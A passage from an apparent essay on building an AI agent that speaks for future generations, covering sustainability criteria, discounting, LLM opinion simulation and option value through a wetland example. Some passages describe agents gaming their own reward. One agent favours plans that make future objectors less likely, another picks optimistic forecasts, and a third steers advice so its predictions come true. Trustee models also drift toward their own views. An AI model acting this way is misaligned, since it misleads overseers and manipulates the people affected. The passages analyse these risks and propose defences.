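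Krysiak and Krysiak take their criterion from work on fair division, which calls a division envy-free if nobody prefers another person's goods to their own. They ask that no later generation prefer the present generation's situation to its own. Nobody can guarantee this when tastes are uncertain, so they cap the probability of failure. A change to the stocks is sustainable at level α if, for every generation up to the planning horizon, the probability that it would want to reverse the change is at most α. Each later generation must follow the same rule towards its own successors.

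For a small change, a generation wants a reversal if

*U*<sub>K</sub> Δ*K* + *U*<sub>N</sub> Δ*N* < 0,

where Δ*K* and Δ*N* are the changes in the stocks, and *U*<sub>K</sub> and *U*<sub>N</sub> are the welfare that this generation would get from one more unit of each. The left side compares two situations using one generation's own tastes, so welfare never has to be compared across generations. The non-identity problem does not arise either, provided that "reverse" refers to living conditions. If it meant undoing the events that led to their own births, hardly anyone would want it.

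Several familiar rules turn out to be special cases:

- If tastes are certain and welfare is comparable across generations, the criterion becomes non-declining welfare, the requirement that no generation be worse off than the present one.
- If α is 0.5, and the probabilities are symmetric with no trend towards either stock, it becomes weak sustainability, with a combined measure of the two stocks in place of total wealth.
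- If α is 0 and no taste is too extreme to be possible, it becomes strong sustainability, and neither stock may shrink.

Krysiak and Krysiak find weak sustainability ethically objectionable because it allows up to an even chance that a later generation will regret the exchange. They find strong sustainability extremely restrictive because it allows no chance of regret. They prefer a position in between, but it requires some knowledge of future tastes. If every preference type is equally likely for even one generation within the horizon, any α below 0.5 results in strong sustainability.

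Their worked example shows how much depends on that knowledge. One unit of nature can become one unit of capital, the horizon is 100 generations, and the uncertainty about types follows a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of generations. For one standard welfare function, the formula gives the smallest ratio of nature to capital at which converting a little more nature is still allowed. The ratio is *e* raised to the power 10*z*σ, where σ is the width of the curve after one generation and *z* is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share α in the tail. Putting in some of their values for σ gives:

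| Accepted chance of regret (α) | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.6 | 168 |
| 2.5% | 1.5 | 7.1 | 2,540 |

The choice of α hardly matters when information is good, but when information is poor, a cautious α forbids nearly every conversion. Krysiak and Krysiak also find that ignorance matters more when people can easily substitute capital for nature, which seems backwards. They argue that this happens because easy substitution makes a generation's wants depend more on its type, which nobody knows.

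In the wetland case, "drain and spend" fails at every allowed α, because generations 2 and 3 would want it reversed whatever their tastes. "Keep" changes nothing and always passes. "Drain and invest" has a 50% chance of regret, since a generation that values the wetland would prefer it, at the equivalent of 200, to an income of 130 or 160. It passes at α = 0.5 and fails at anything stricter. The council could also wait until generation 2 knows its own tastes. Waiting has its own value, which the section on irreversible choices calculates.

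The criterion depends on how likely regret is, not on how bad it would be. At α = 10%, a plan with a 9% chance of ruining generation 3 passes, but a plan with an 11% chance of costing it one unit of income fails. Krysiak and Krysiak considered using expected welfare instead, but rejected it because a plan could then pass even if each later generation had an even chance of being worse off. They acknowledge that lowering α also raises the chance of blocking a change that every generation would have welcomed. Krysiak (2008) later formalized this trade-off in *Sustainability and its relation to efficiency under uncertainty*. Because the criterion starts from the status quo, it never requires present people to save more than they already do.

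For an AI agent, the most serious gap in the model is that the probabilities of the types stay the same whatever the present generation does, even though a plan can change later people's tastes. If draining the wetland cuts the chance that later people care about it from 50% to 10%, the chance of regret is also 10%, and "drain and invest" passes at α = 10% because draining made people who would object less likely. An agent rewarded for low regret could learn to favour plans that produce undemanding people. A simple defence is to fix the probabilities at what they would be if the wetland stayed. This biases the agent towards preservation, but a later council can still drain a wetland that this one kept by mistake.

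### When a language model fills in the wants

A designer may skip all of this and ask a language model what future people would want. The closest evidence on the results of doing so is *From Delegates to Trustees*, a 2025 experiment by Fulay, Zhu, Roy and Bakker on models' default biases.

The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, with biographies. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted for each of them on ten contested proposals, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, either in the short and long term or in each of six five-year periods. A formula then combined these scores, with different weights on the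 future. The researchers also asked each model for its own view, with no voter in the prompt.

On the contested proposals, weighting the long term heavily moved the votes towards the model's own view:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's own view | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

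For instance, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shift came mostly from Republican voters, whose agreement with the models' views rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while Democrats' agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Among voters earning under $50,000, it rose from 54% to 76%.

On questions where experts agree, the long-term trustees moved towards the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Only GPT-4o mini became less aligned with expert opinion on average, because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

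The experiment can't show whether the models used good judgment on settled questions and were biased on open ones, or moved towards their own views on both. Their own views already matched the experts' on the settled questions, so either explanation fits the results. An agent for future people also needs a broader idea of the long term than the experiment's, in which the trustee looked thirty years ahead in the life of one existing voter. And the voters were invented, so nobody could check whether the trustees served them well. Still, the value of the wetland is contested, and a model asked to weigh generation 3's interests in it would probably report something close to its own opinion of wetlands.

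### Simulated respondents, and why nobody can test them on the unborn

Researchers have tested much more thoroughly whether models can predict the opinions of living people, and the early results were encouraging. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a 2026 benchmark, traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys by giving a model demographic descriptions.

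*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also lists the sceptical replies, one of which is that a model's answers change with the order and labelling of the options. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Models given extra training on survey results predicted opinions better, including those of subpopulations and survey waves absent from the training. The paper leaves open whether they can follow opinions that change over time.

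A large test from September 2026 suggests that tracking changes in people's views is hard. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared three surveys of American adults with answers from "digital twins" played by Claude Opus 4.6. Each twin copied one real panelist who had also completed an earlier survey on politics (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. The average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats.

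Two of the failures matter for predicting what future people will want. The twins missed a change in opinion, and their estimate was out of date. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins gave 46% both times, a level that Pew's own polls had last recorded in early 2025. If a model can lag a year behind the opinions of living people, its predictions about generation 3 may well describe the people in its training data instead.

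The twins also agreed with one another too much. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of them answered that China gains more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42% of real adults. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes the same loss of variety in even the best models, and notes that training a raw model to be an assistant makes it worse. In the wetland case, if future people were evenly split on whether they cared but a model predicted that 98% wouldn't, it would put the chance of regret at about 2%, and "drain and invest" would pass almost any test.

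Several of these researchers call for checking simulations against real people before relying on them. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) asks for a fresh check for each new use, and *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) asks for a check on the particular population and purpose. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns especially against substituting simulations for people from groups that are scarce in the training data. Unborn people are absent from that data, have given no answers to compare with a simulation, and have taken no survey from which to build a twin. By the time they can answer, the wetland will have been dry for decades.

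The nearest substitute is to test a model's forecasts against a period that has already happened. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) sets up a small version of this test, comparing simulated answers with yearly surveys of computer-security staff from 2017 to 2025, before and after a model's training cutoff. A larger test could train a model only on text from before 1950, then ask it what people today want. A bad result would be a strong reason to distrust such forecasts, but a good result would be weaker evidence for them, because it would cover only one stretch of history and the next may not resemble it.

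It therefore seems wiser for the council to set the probabilities of what later people will want itself, publish them, and have the agent report how much they would have to change to alter its recommendation. Under Krysiak and Krysiak's criterion, "drain and invest" passes only if the chance that later people will care about the wetland is no higher than α, the chance of regret the council accepts. If α is 10%, the council can argue in public about whether the chance is above 10%, a question its residents can understand and dispute without a model's help.

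## Maximizing projected welfare

Once the council has published its probabilities, the agent can forecast how well people would live under each plan, add up the results and recommend the plan with the highest total. Economists compare climate policies in a similar way, and the British government uses a simplified version to judge roads and hospitals. The main advantage for a drafter is that the totals rank every plan against every other, which a voting agent needs. The method also shows how much of one good makes up for the loss of another, which a negotiating agent needs. But the drafter has to choose a few numbers that can reverse the ranking, and trust forecasts that nobody can check for decades.

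### The sum and its weights

The objective is

*W* = Σ β<sup>*t*</sup> *n*<sub>*t*</sub> *u*(*c*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where the sum starts at *t* = 0 for generation 1 and runs to the end of the agent's time span. In each generation, *n* is the number of people, *c* is their average income and *u*(*c*) is the welfare one person gets from that income. The weight β sets how much each generation's welfare counts relative to the one before. With β = 1, all generations count equally. With β = 0.5, generation 3's welfare counts a quarter as much as generation 1's. When the agent is unsure of an income, it works out *W* for each possibility and averages the results by their probabilities.

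A population rule must specify whether to multiply by *n*, which income counts as zero welfare, and what the agent does when a plan changes *n*. In the wetland case, the generations are equal in size, so *n* cancels out.

### From weights on welfare to a discount rate

Published discount rates usually apply to money rather than welfare. Because extra income adds less welfare for richer people, an extra unit for later people counts for less if they are richer, even when their welfare has full weight. The Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, combines both reasons for discounting:

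*r* = δ + μ*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate on money and *g* is the yearly growth of income per person. Pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight merely because it comes later. Inequality aversion, μ, sets how fast the value of an extra unit of income falls as income rises. Doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra unit to her if μ is 1, as it is for the logarithm in the wetland case, and cuts it to a quarter if μ is 2.

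An extra unit of income is worth *c*<sup>−μ</sup> to someone with income *c*. If income grows at rate *g*, this value is multiplied by *e*<sup>−μ*gt*</sup> over *t* years. Pure time preference at rate δ multiplies the weight on welfare *t* years from now by *e*<sup>−δ*t*</sup>. The product of these two factors is *e*<sup>−(δ + μ*g*)*t*</sup>, which is equivalent to discounting at a constant rate of δ + μ*g*.

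Only δ counts people for less because they live later. Ramsey thought this was indefensible. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* likewise recommends setting δ to zero, because any higher value favours present people over later ones, which is hard to justify morally. The other term, μ*g*, gives less weight to an extra unit for a richer person, whether they live now or later, so it favours later people when they are poorer. Under "drain and spend", generation 1 has 160 and generation 3 has 80, so an extra unit is worth twice as much to generation 3.

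The population rule also affects *r*. If the objective counts the average welfare of each generation instead of the total, a given sum raises the average by less when more people share it, so the discount rate on such sums rises by the rate of population growth.

### Why Stern and Nordhaus disagreed

The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, called for immediate and drastic cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of the climate, recommended starting slowly. *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2017) quotes the economist Robert Pindyck, who notes that Nordhaus's results implied about $20 or less of damage per tonne of carbon, while Stern's implied more than $200. According to Pindyck, each would have come close to the other's answer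 with the other's discounting assumptions.

The table shows the assumptions usually attributed to each, with a third row that gives Nordhaus Stern's pure time preference.

| Assumptions | δ | μ | *g* | *r* | Value today of a loss of 1,000,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about 249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about 4,700 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | about 18,000 |

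Spending 10,000 now to prevent the loss is well worth it at Stern's rate but not at Nordhaus's. As the third row shows, pure time preference accounts for only about a third of the difference between the rates. The rest comes from different assumptions about how fast incomes will grow and how much less an extra unit of income is worth to richer people. An agent whose drafter sets δ to zero, to treat generations impartially, could therefore still give very little weight to a loss a century from now.

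Nordhaus chose his numbers so that his model would match the returns investors actually earn. The argument for this is that 4,700 invested at 5.5% grows to about a million in a century. If that return is available, spending 10,000 to prevent the loss leaves later people worse off than investing the 10,000 for them. The argument is good if someone actually makes the investment and nobody spends it along the way. It justifies "drain and invest" over a costly way of protecting the wetland, but not "drain and spend". An agent that discounts at the market return should therefore check that the plan includes the investment.

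Stern's δ of 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity dies out, about 10% over a century. Critics argued that his values would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. In the simplest growth model, the best share of income to save is (*R* − δ)/(μ*R*), where *R* is the return on capital. The economist Partha Dasgupta objected that with a 4% return, Stern's δ and μ imply saving 97.5% of income. Raising μ to 2 lowers this to about 49%. A drafter can therefore reject pure time preference without requiring people to save nearly all their income, provided that μ is high enough, but a high μ also raises the discount rate whenever incomes grow.

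### What the British government now uses

The British finance ministry, HM Treasury, sets a discount rate in the Green Book, its manual for judging public projects. For over twenty years the rate was 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with μ = 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended cutting it to 3%. The Treasury announced the cut in September (Parashuraman, Reuters), and the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported in November that the Budget had confirmed it. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

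Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5%, raise μ to 1.25 and lower growth to 1.5%. They then subtract 0.5% for rare economic disasters, because saving is more valuable when the future might be much poorer. The result is 1.875%. They don't take this figure literally, and they settle on 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidance. They add 1% because the benefits of most projects tend to be largest when the economy is doing well and people need them least.

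They also recommend lower rates for distant years, 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76, because growth is uncertain. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Averaging a future sum's present values at those two rates is equivalent to discounting it at about 2.8% if it arrives in 10 years, but at about 1.7% if it arrives in 100. Over a century, the present value at 5% is close to zero, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case. The HM Treasury schedule that this one would replace also declined, from 3.5% to 3% and then 2.5%. A loss of 1,000,000 in a century counts as about 51,000 today under the Treasury schedule and about 78,000 under the recommended one.

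A project that pays off mainly in disasters, such as preparing for a pandemic, would get a lower rate, starting at 1.5% and falling to 0.75%. At those rates, the loss counts as about 339,000, more than at Stern's rate. An agent for future people could reasonably ask whether a wetland that absorbs floods qualifies, and the council should expect disputes because Freeman and Groom want to reserve the lower rate for exceptional cases.

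Several of their other recommendations bear on how to write the objective:

- The discount rate should cover only timing and risk. If natural goods become more valuable as people get richer, the forecast benefits should show it, and by default the value of ecosystem services should rise in line with income. This would do nothing for the wetland under "keep", where incomes don't grow and the open question is about tastes.
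- Appraisers should use one rate and stop testing alternatives. For projects that affect later generations, they should publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people can discuss fairness separately.
- Beyond 125 years, and for projects large enough to change the economy, appraisers should work out the effects on welfare directly.

Prescribing a single discount rate stops the council or the agent from trying several and keeping the one that favours its preferred plan. But using only one rate hides how much the recommendation depends on it, and future people, who can't object to the rate, have the most to lose from that. The agent should use the prescribed rate and also report the rate at which its recommendation would change.

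The wetland plans change the whole region's income by as much as 60%, so here the agent should compare total welfare rather than discount sums of money. The drafter must not discount that welfare at a rate meant for money, because the logarithm already reduces the value of income to richer generations, and using the Green Book's 3% rate as well would count growth twice. The proper Green Book rate is the 0.5% for pure time preference. If a generation lasts 30 years, that rate gives a β of about 0.86, while 3% gives about 0.41.

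### The wetland under the sum

The table gives the total for each plan under four versions of the objective.

| Plan | All three generations, equal weights | All three, β = 0.5 | Generations 2 and 3, equal weights | Generations 2 and 3, with the wetland's uncertain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 13.82 | 8.06 | 9.21 | 9.90 |
| Drain and invest | 14.55 | 8.31 | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Drain and spend | 13.96 | 8.42 | 8.88 | 8.88 |

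When all three generations count equally, "drain and invest" has the highest total, and "drain and spend" comes second, ahead of "keep". Under "drain and spend", generation 1's gain of 60% adds 0.47 to the total, and the later losses of 10% and 20% subtract only 0.33. An impartial sum can therefore increase when living people enrich themselves by making their descendants worse off, if they gain enough. This is consistent with the theory, but it conflicts with the purpose of an agent that speaks for the descendants.

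With β = 0.5, "drain and spend" moves into first place. The ranking changes at a β of about 0.6, which is a pure time preference of roughly 1.7% a year if a generation lasts 30 years. Nordhaus's 1.5% is just below this rate, and the 3% used by mistake is well above it.

Under the beneficiary clause suggested earlier, the agent counts only generations 2 and 3. "Drain and spend" then comes last whatever β is, because both generations are poorer under it than under "keep". Leaving the living out of the sum protects later people from this plan far more reliably than arguing for a lower discount rate does. But the sum also places no limit on what the living give up. If a fourth plan differed from "keep" only by cutting generation 1's income to 10 and raising generation 3's by one unit, the agent would prefer it. The council has to set that limit itself, by voting or by restricting which plans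 the agent may propose.

Adding the wetland's uncertain value brings "keep" almost level. A generation that may or may not care about it has an expected welfare of 4.95, halfway between the logarithms of 100 and 200, and two such generations have 9.90. "Drain and invest" still leads, but by a margin equal to about 2% of each later generation's income. Small changes reverse the order:

- If the chance that later people care rises from 50% to 53%, "keep" wins.
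- If those who care value the wetland at more than 108 of income, instead of 100, "keep" wins.
- If μ is 0, so that welfare is simply income, "keep" wins by 300 to 290.

The last of these results looks odd because a higher μ is meant to express more concern for the worse off, but μ also sets how much the agent dislikes risk. The value of "keep" depends on later tastes, which are uncertain, while the case treats the income from "drain and invest" as certain, so any aversion to risk favours draining. A drafter who chooses μ with equality in mind also sets how cautious the agent will be, which she may not intend.

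Discounting also has a counterintuitive effect here, because it can favour keeping the wetland. Suppose the agent still counts only generations 2 and 3 but gives generation 3 less weight. Once β falls below about 0.68, "keep" beats "drain and invest", because the wetland's possible value reaches generation 2 in full, while the investment benefits generation 3 most. A lower discount rate favours whichever plan brings its benefits later, which is not always the one that protects nature.

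These totals also leave out the gain from keeping the wetland until generation 2 knows its own tastes, which the next section calculates.

### When the future has no last generation

If the agent's time span should last as long as the plans differ, as suggested earlier, three generations are only a start. If the span has no end, equal weights can't rank plans that give every generation at least some fixed positive amount of welfare, because the total is infinite under each plan. Averaging doesn't help. Chichilnisky points out in *What Is Sustainable Development?* that each of *N* generations then gets a weight of 1/*N*, which shrinks to zero as *N* grows without limit.

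When there are infinitely many generations, giving no importance to when people live can conflict with preferring policies that help someone and harm nobody, whatever formula the agent uses. Suppose welfare alternates forever between 0 and 1, and a policy raises the first generation from 0 to 1 without affecting anyone else. The policy is an improvement because one generation gains and nobody loses. But the sequences with and without the policy both contain infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so reordering the generations turns one into the other. An agent that gives no importance to when people live would have to rank the two sequences as equal.

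Equal treatment is too strong a demand even if it only requires the agent to be indifferent when a finite number of generations change places. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no numerical score for infinite sequences can meet this requirement, rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and never jump when welfare changes slightly. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no such score exists even if jumps are allowed.

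The proof constructs a pair of sequences for every number between 0 and 1. One generation is better off in the second sequence of each pair, so that sequence must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Equal treatment and the requirement to reward every gain together keep the gaps for different numbers from overlapping. Every gap contains a fraction, and gaps that don't overlap contain different fractions. But there are far more numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so the gaps can't all fit.

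Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that rankings of this kind can exist without a score. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed, in separate papers, that nobody can write one down explicitly, so nobody could program an agent to use one. A drafter therefore has to give something up. She could end the time span at a fixed date, which gives everyone after it no weight. She could accept a partial ranking, such as the overtaking criterion, which prefers one path to another if its running total stays ahead from some date on. This rule can't rank two paths whose totals keep crossing, which may be acceptable for an adviser but not for a voter. Or she could discount welfare.

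Discounting seems least objectionable when δ represents only the chance that nobody will be alive, because the agent then gives equal weight to everyone who lives. The sum is finite as long as that chance doesn't fall toward zero over time. But δ must then be a real estimate of the risk. The Green Book used to include 1% for catastrophic risk. If that were all extinction risk, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Freeman and Groom note that the 1% also covered other risks, in unspecified amounts.

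### Chichilnisky's alternative

Chichilnisky objects that discounting creates a "dictatorship of the present". If welfare has an upper limit and one path has a higher discounted sum than another, there is always some generation after which nothing that happens could reverse the ranking. With a discount factor of β = 0.5, all the generations after the tenth together have less than 0.1% of the total weight. A criterion based only on the long-run average has the opposite fault, because no finite number of generations can affect it, however badly they live.

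She requires a criterion to avoid both dictatorships, and also to rank all paths and to count a gain to any generation as an improvement. The criterion she derives adds a discounted sum to a term for the long run:

*W* = Σ λ<sub>*g*</sub> *a*<sub>*g*</sub> + φ(*a*)

Here *a*<sub>*g*</sub> is the welfare of generation *g*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights λ<sub>*g*</sub> are positive and have a finite sum. The term φ depends only on long-run welfare, and if welfare converges to some level, φ is proportional to that level. She proves that every continuous criterion meeting her requirements has this form if the rate at which it trades one generation's welfare for another's does not depend on how well off they are. The impossibility results do not apply to this criterion because it does not treat generations equally, since nearer generations still have larger individual weights.

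Suppose one policy gives the first three generations a welfare of 1 and everyone afterwards 0.2, and another gives everyone 0.6. With β = 0.5 and generation weights that sum to 1, the first policy has a discounted part of 0.9 and a long-run part of 0.2, while both parts are 0.6 for the second. If the two parts count equally, the second policy scores higher, by 0.6 to 0.55. The first policy scores higher only if the discounted part gets more than about 57% of the weight. The axioms require only that both parts get some weight, so the drafter still has to choose the balance.

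The long-run term can leave an agent that acts over many years without a best plan. Under a constant positive discount rate, the agent would always gain by using a resource heavily for a little longer and restoring it later, because no finite delay changes the long run. For a renewable resource, Chichilnisky reports that a best plan exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time. The plan then approaches what she calls the green golden rule, the highest level of welfare people can sustain for ever. She adds that people's own discount rates seem to fall in this way, from about 15% or more for the next few years to about 2% for a century ahead, though she calls that evidence tentative.

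In the wetland case, the criterion rewards investment as readily as conservation. If every generation after the third lives as generation 3 does, the long-run term is 5.08 (the logarithm of 160) for "drain and invest", 4.95 for "keep" with the wetland's uncertain value, and 4.38 for "drain and spend". The figure for "drain and invest" assumes that an income of 160 will last forever, which roads and machines are unlikely to support because they wear out.

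Extending the horizon changes the ranking here even without the long-run term. With β = 0.5, "drain and spend" scored highest when only the first three generations counted. If all later generations are also counted and live like generation 3, "drain and invest" scores higher than "drain and spend", 9.58 to 9.52.

### Forecasts that the agent writes itself

Every income in these sums is a forecast, and long-range economic forecasts have a poor record. Heal and Millner describe the problem in models that combine the climate and the economy, where modellers often set the future path of population or national income by hand. The formula that turns warming into economic damage has little evidence behind it, because the world has not yet warmed enough to test it. The underlying growth models have had only patchy success at prediction elsewhere, so their fit to the past century is weak evidence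 that they will predict the next one.

Averaging several models helps less than it appears to. Heal and Millner show twenty published probability distributions for how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. These distributions are not independent, because the modellers use much of the same data and physics. The runs would not be independent either if an agent ran one language model twenty times and reported the average as a consensus.

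The wetland case shows how accurate the forecasts would have to be. Under "drain and invest", generation 3's income is projected to be 160, but "keep" gives the higher sum if that income turns out to be 153. With 30-year generations, that is the difference between growth of 0.79% and 0.71% a year. Freeman and Groom give a plausible range of 1% to 1.75% for British growth, which is nearly ten times as wide. The sum can still rule out "drain and spend" for later generations, but it can't reliably rank the other two plans.

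The problem gets worse if the council scores the agent by projected welfare and the agent makes the projections. The agent can then raise its score with a better plan or a more optimistic forecast, and the forecast is usually easier. It could do this using only defensible assumptions. Over 60 years, an income of 100 grows to about 182 at 1% a year and about 283 at 1.75%. Using the higher rate for one plan and the lower rate for another adds 0.44 to the difference in generation 3's welfare, about eleven times the gap between "keep" and "drain and invest". An agent trained by trial and error on this score could learn to favour optimistic assumptions without anyone intending it.

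Even an honest agent that compares many plans tends to overstate the value of the one it ranks highest, for the reason given in the first section. Suppose its errors are independent, average zero and are typically about 0.1 on the welfare scale, which is roughly a 10% mistake in one generation's income. If the plans are equally good, the agent overstates the top plan's value by an average of about 0.15 when it compares 10 plans and about 0.25 when it compares 100.

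An agent that can act after the decision may also make its own forecasts come true. If it has predicted that nobody will care about the wetland, and it advises the council on schools and footpaths, it could recommend fewer school visits and less public access. This would help produce the indifference it predicted and make its forecast look accurate.

The council's best protection is to separate forecasting from planning. As with the probabilities of later tastes, the council itself should fix the growth rate and the return on investment before anyone proposes a plan, and apply the same figures to every plan. Someone other than the agent should make the forecasts, and the council should reward that forecaster only for accuracy, regardless of how much welfare the forecasts predict. For events that happen soon enough to observe, a suitable penalty is the squared difference between the stated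 probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the chance of a flood within five years is 50% then minimizes her expected penalty by saying 50%. Saying 70% would raise it from 0.25 to 0.29.

Checking forecasts against outcomes works for floods in the next five years and for the sale price of the drained land. It can't test a forecast of generation 3's income before generation 3 arrives, and accuracy over five years is limited evidence of accuracy over sixty. For distant outcomes, the agent should report the range of forecasts under which each plan has the highest projected welfare. If 153 and 160 are both believable incomes for generation 3, it should tell the council that projected welfare gives no clear answer between keeping the wetland and draining it to invest.

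## Keeping irreversible choices open

Projected welfare for generations 2 and 3 was slightly higher under "drain and invest" (9.94) than under "keep" (9.90). That comparison treats both plans as final, but only draining is irreversible. If the council keeps the wetland, generation 2 can still drain it after finding out whether people care about it, so an agent that overlooks this option undervalues keeping.

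Economists call the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known quasi-option value, or often just option value. The idea dates from 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one version and Claude Henry another. The political theorist Felix Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, recounts Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest that people could preserve or log. Under an ordinary calculation, people should log the forest if the expected gains exceed the expected losses. But logging is practically irreversible, so if people are likely to want the forest back before long, it is generally better to wait, even when logging passes the ordinary test. Logging destroys the chance to act on what people learn later, and this loss is in addition to the expected value of the trees.

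According to Beltratti and colleagues, Henry expressed this cost as an option value, defined as the amount a person would pay to decide with full information instead of settling everything at the start. Planners who ignore option value conserve too little.

### Letting generation 2 decide

The table gives the total welfare of generations 2 and 3, first if both care about the wetland and then if neither does. The council thinks these two cases are equally likely.

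| Plan | They care | They don't care | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain and invest now | 9.94 | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Keep, with no later choice | 10.60 | 9.21 | 9.90 |
| Keep, and let generation 2 decide | 10.60 | 9.47 | 10.03 |

If generation 2 cares about the wetland, it keeps the wetland, and both generations live as well as they would on an income of 200. Otherwise, it drains the wetland and invests, which raises generation 3's income to 130. Being able to choose later raises the average for keeping from 9.90 to 10.03, so keeping now beats draining. This 0.13 increase is the quasi-option value. In Henry's terms, counting the wetland's worth as income, each later generation could give up about 6% of its income for the right to choose and be no worse off than if nobody could ever drain the wetland.

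If nobody turns out to care, waiting leaves generations 2 and 3 with 30 less each than if the council had drained at once, and lowers their total welfare by 0.47. If they do care, waiting raises it by 0.65. Waiting is therefore the better choice when the chance that later people care is above about 42%. Without the option to choose later, that chance had to reach 53%.

A large quasi-option value doesn't always justify waiting. If the chance that later people care were only 20%, the quasi-option value would rise to 0.21, because generation 2 would very probably choose to drain. But draining now would still be better than waiting by 0.25, since waiting would probably just delay the investment. An agent should compare the totals, including the later choice, rather than maximize quasi-option value.

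Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, show that quasi-option value also differs from the ordinary value of information, though other economists had equated the two. If nobody could learn anything, the council's best plan would be "drain", with a value of 9.94. If generation 2 can learn and choose, the best plan is "keep", with a value of 10.03. The value of information is therefore 0.09, the improvement in the best plan, while quasi-option value is 0.13, the improvement in "keep" alone.

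Fisher and Krutilla also prove that, where people can develop part of a site, the prospect of learning increases the share worth preserving. Suppose the council can drain any part of the wetland, and that the extra income is proportional to the area drained and the wetland's worth to the area kept. If generation 2 can't change the decision, the best plan for later people is to drain about 65 hectares, because a mixture partly protects them whatever their tastes turn out to be. If generation 2 can decide whether to drain what remains, the best plan is to drain none now.

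### What kind of news matters

Westeren says this kind of value exists only if the act is at least partly irreversible, the decision can wait, and news might arrive that counts against the act. He cites the economist Ben Bernanke, who showed that only the possibility of bad news can justify postponing an investment that already looks worthwhile. In the wetland case, the bad news would be that generation 2 loves the wetland. News that favored draining would not change the plans of a council that already wanted to drain.

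The council's 50% covers only tastes, but Westeren adds two other sources of bad news. Something may become useful, or people may discover that it was valuable all along. Fisher and Krutilla's example of a new use is a wild perennial relative of corn, which botanists found in a remote part of Mexico that was due for development. American farmers then spent about $150 a hectare each year preparing and seeding 28 million hectares of corn, so a successful perennial hybrid might have saved them around $4 billion a year. Fisher and Krutilla call this figure highly conjectural. An agent can include such possibilities by raising the chance it assigns to later people wanting the wetland, but nobody can estimate them well, and an advocate for preservation could use them to justify almost any figure.

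We also learn nothing by waiting if the only way to learn is to act. If the main doubt were whether the drained soil would grow crops, the council would learn more by draining two hectares than by waiting thirty years.

### When uncertainty gives no reason to conserve

It would be easy to conclude that uncertainty about later tastes always favours preservation. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal show that it doesn't. In their model, people use up a fixed stock of a resource. At some unknown date, their enjoyment of it will be multiplied by 1 + *a* with probability *q*, or by 1 − *b* with probability 1 − *q*. The average multiplier is

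Γ = *q*(1 + *a*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

If Γ is 1, the best rate of use is the same as if tastes never changed. For instance, if enjoyment is equally likely to rise or fall by half, Γ is 1 and the uncertainty gives no reason to conserve. If enjoyment is equally likely to rise by half or fall by a fifth, Γ is 1.15 and the planner should use the resource more slowly. Beltratti and colleagues conclude that option value is positive only if planners expect later people to care more on average.

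This result differs from the wetland result because the news doesn't change what later planners do. Multiplying all enjoyment by the same number doesn't change the best way to spread out what is left, whichever way tastes have moved. In the wetland case, generation 2 keeps the wetland after one kind of news and drains it after the other. An agent should therefore check whether the expected news would change anyone's decision before crediting a plan with quasi-option value.

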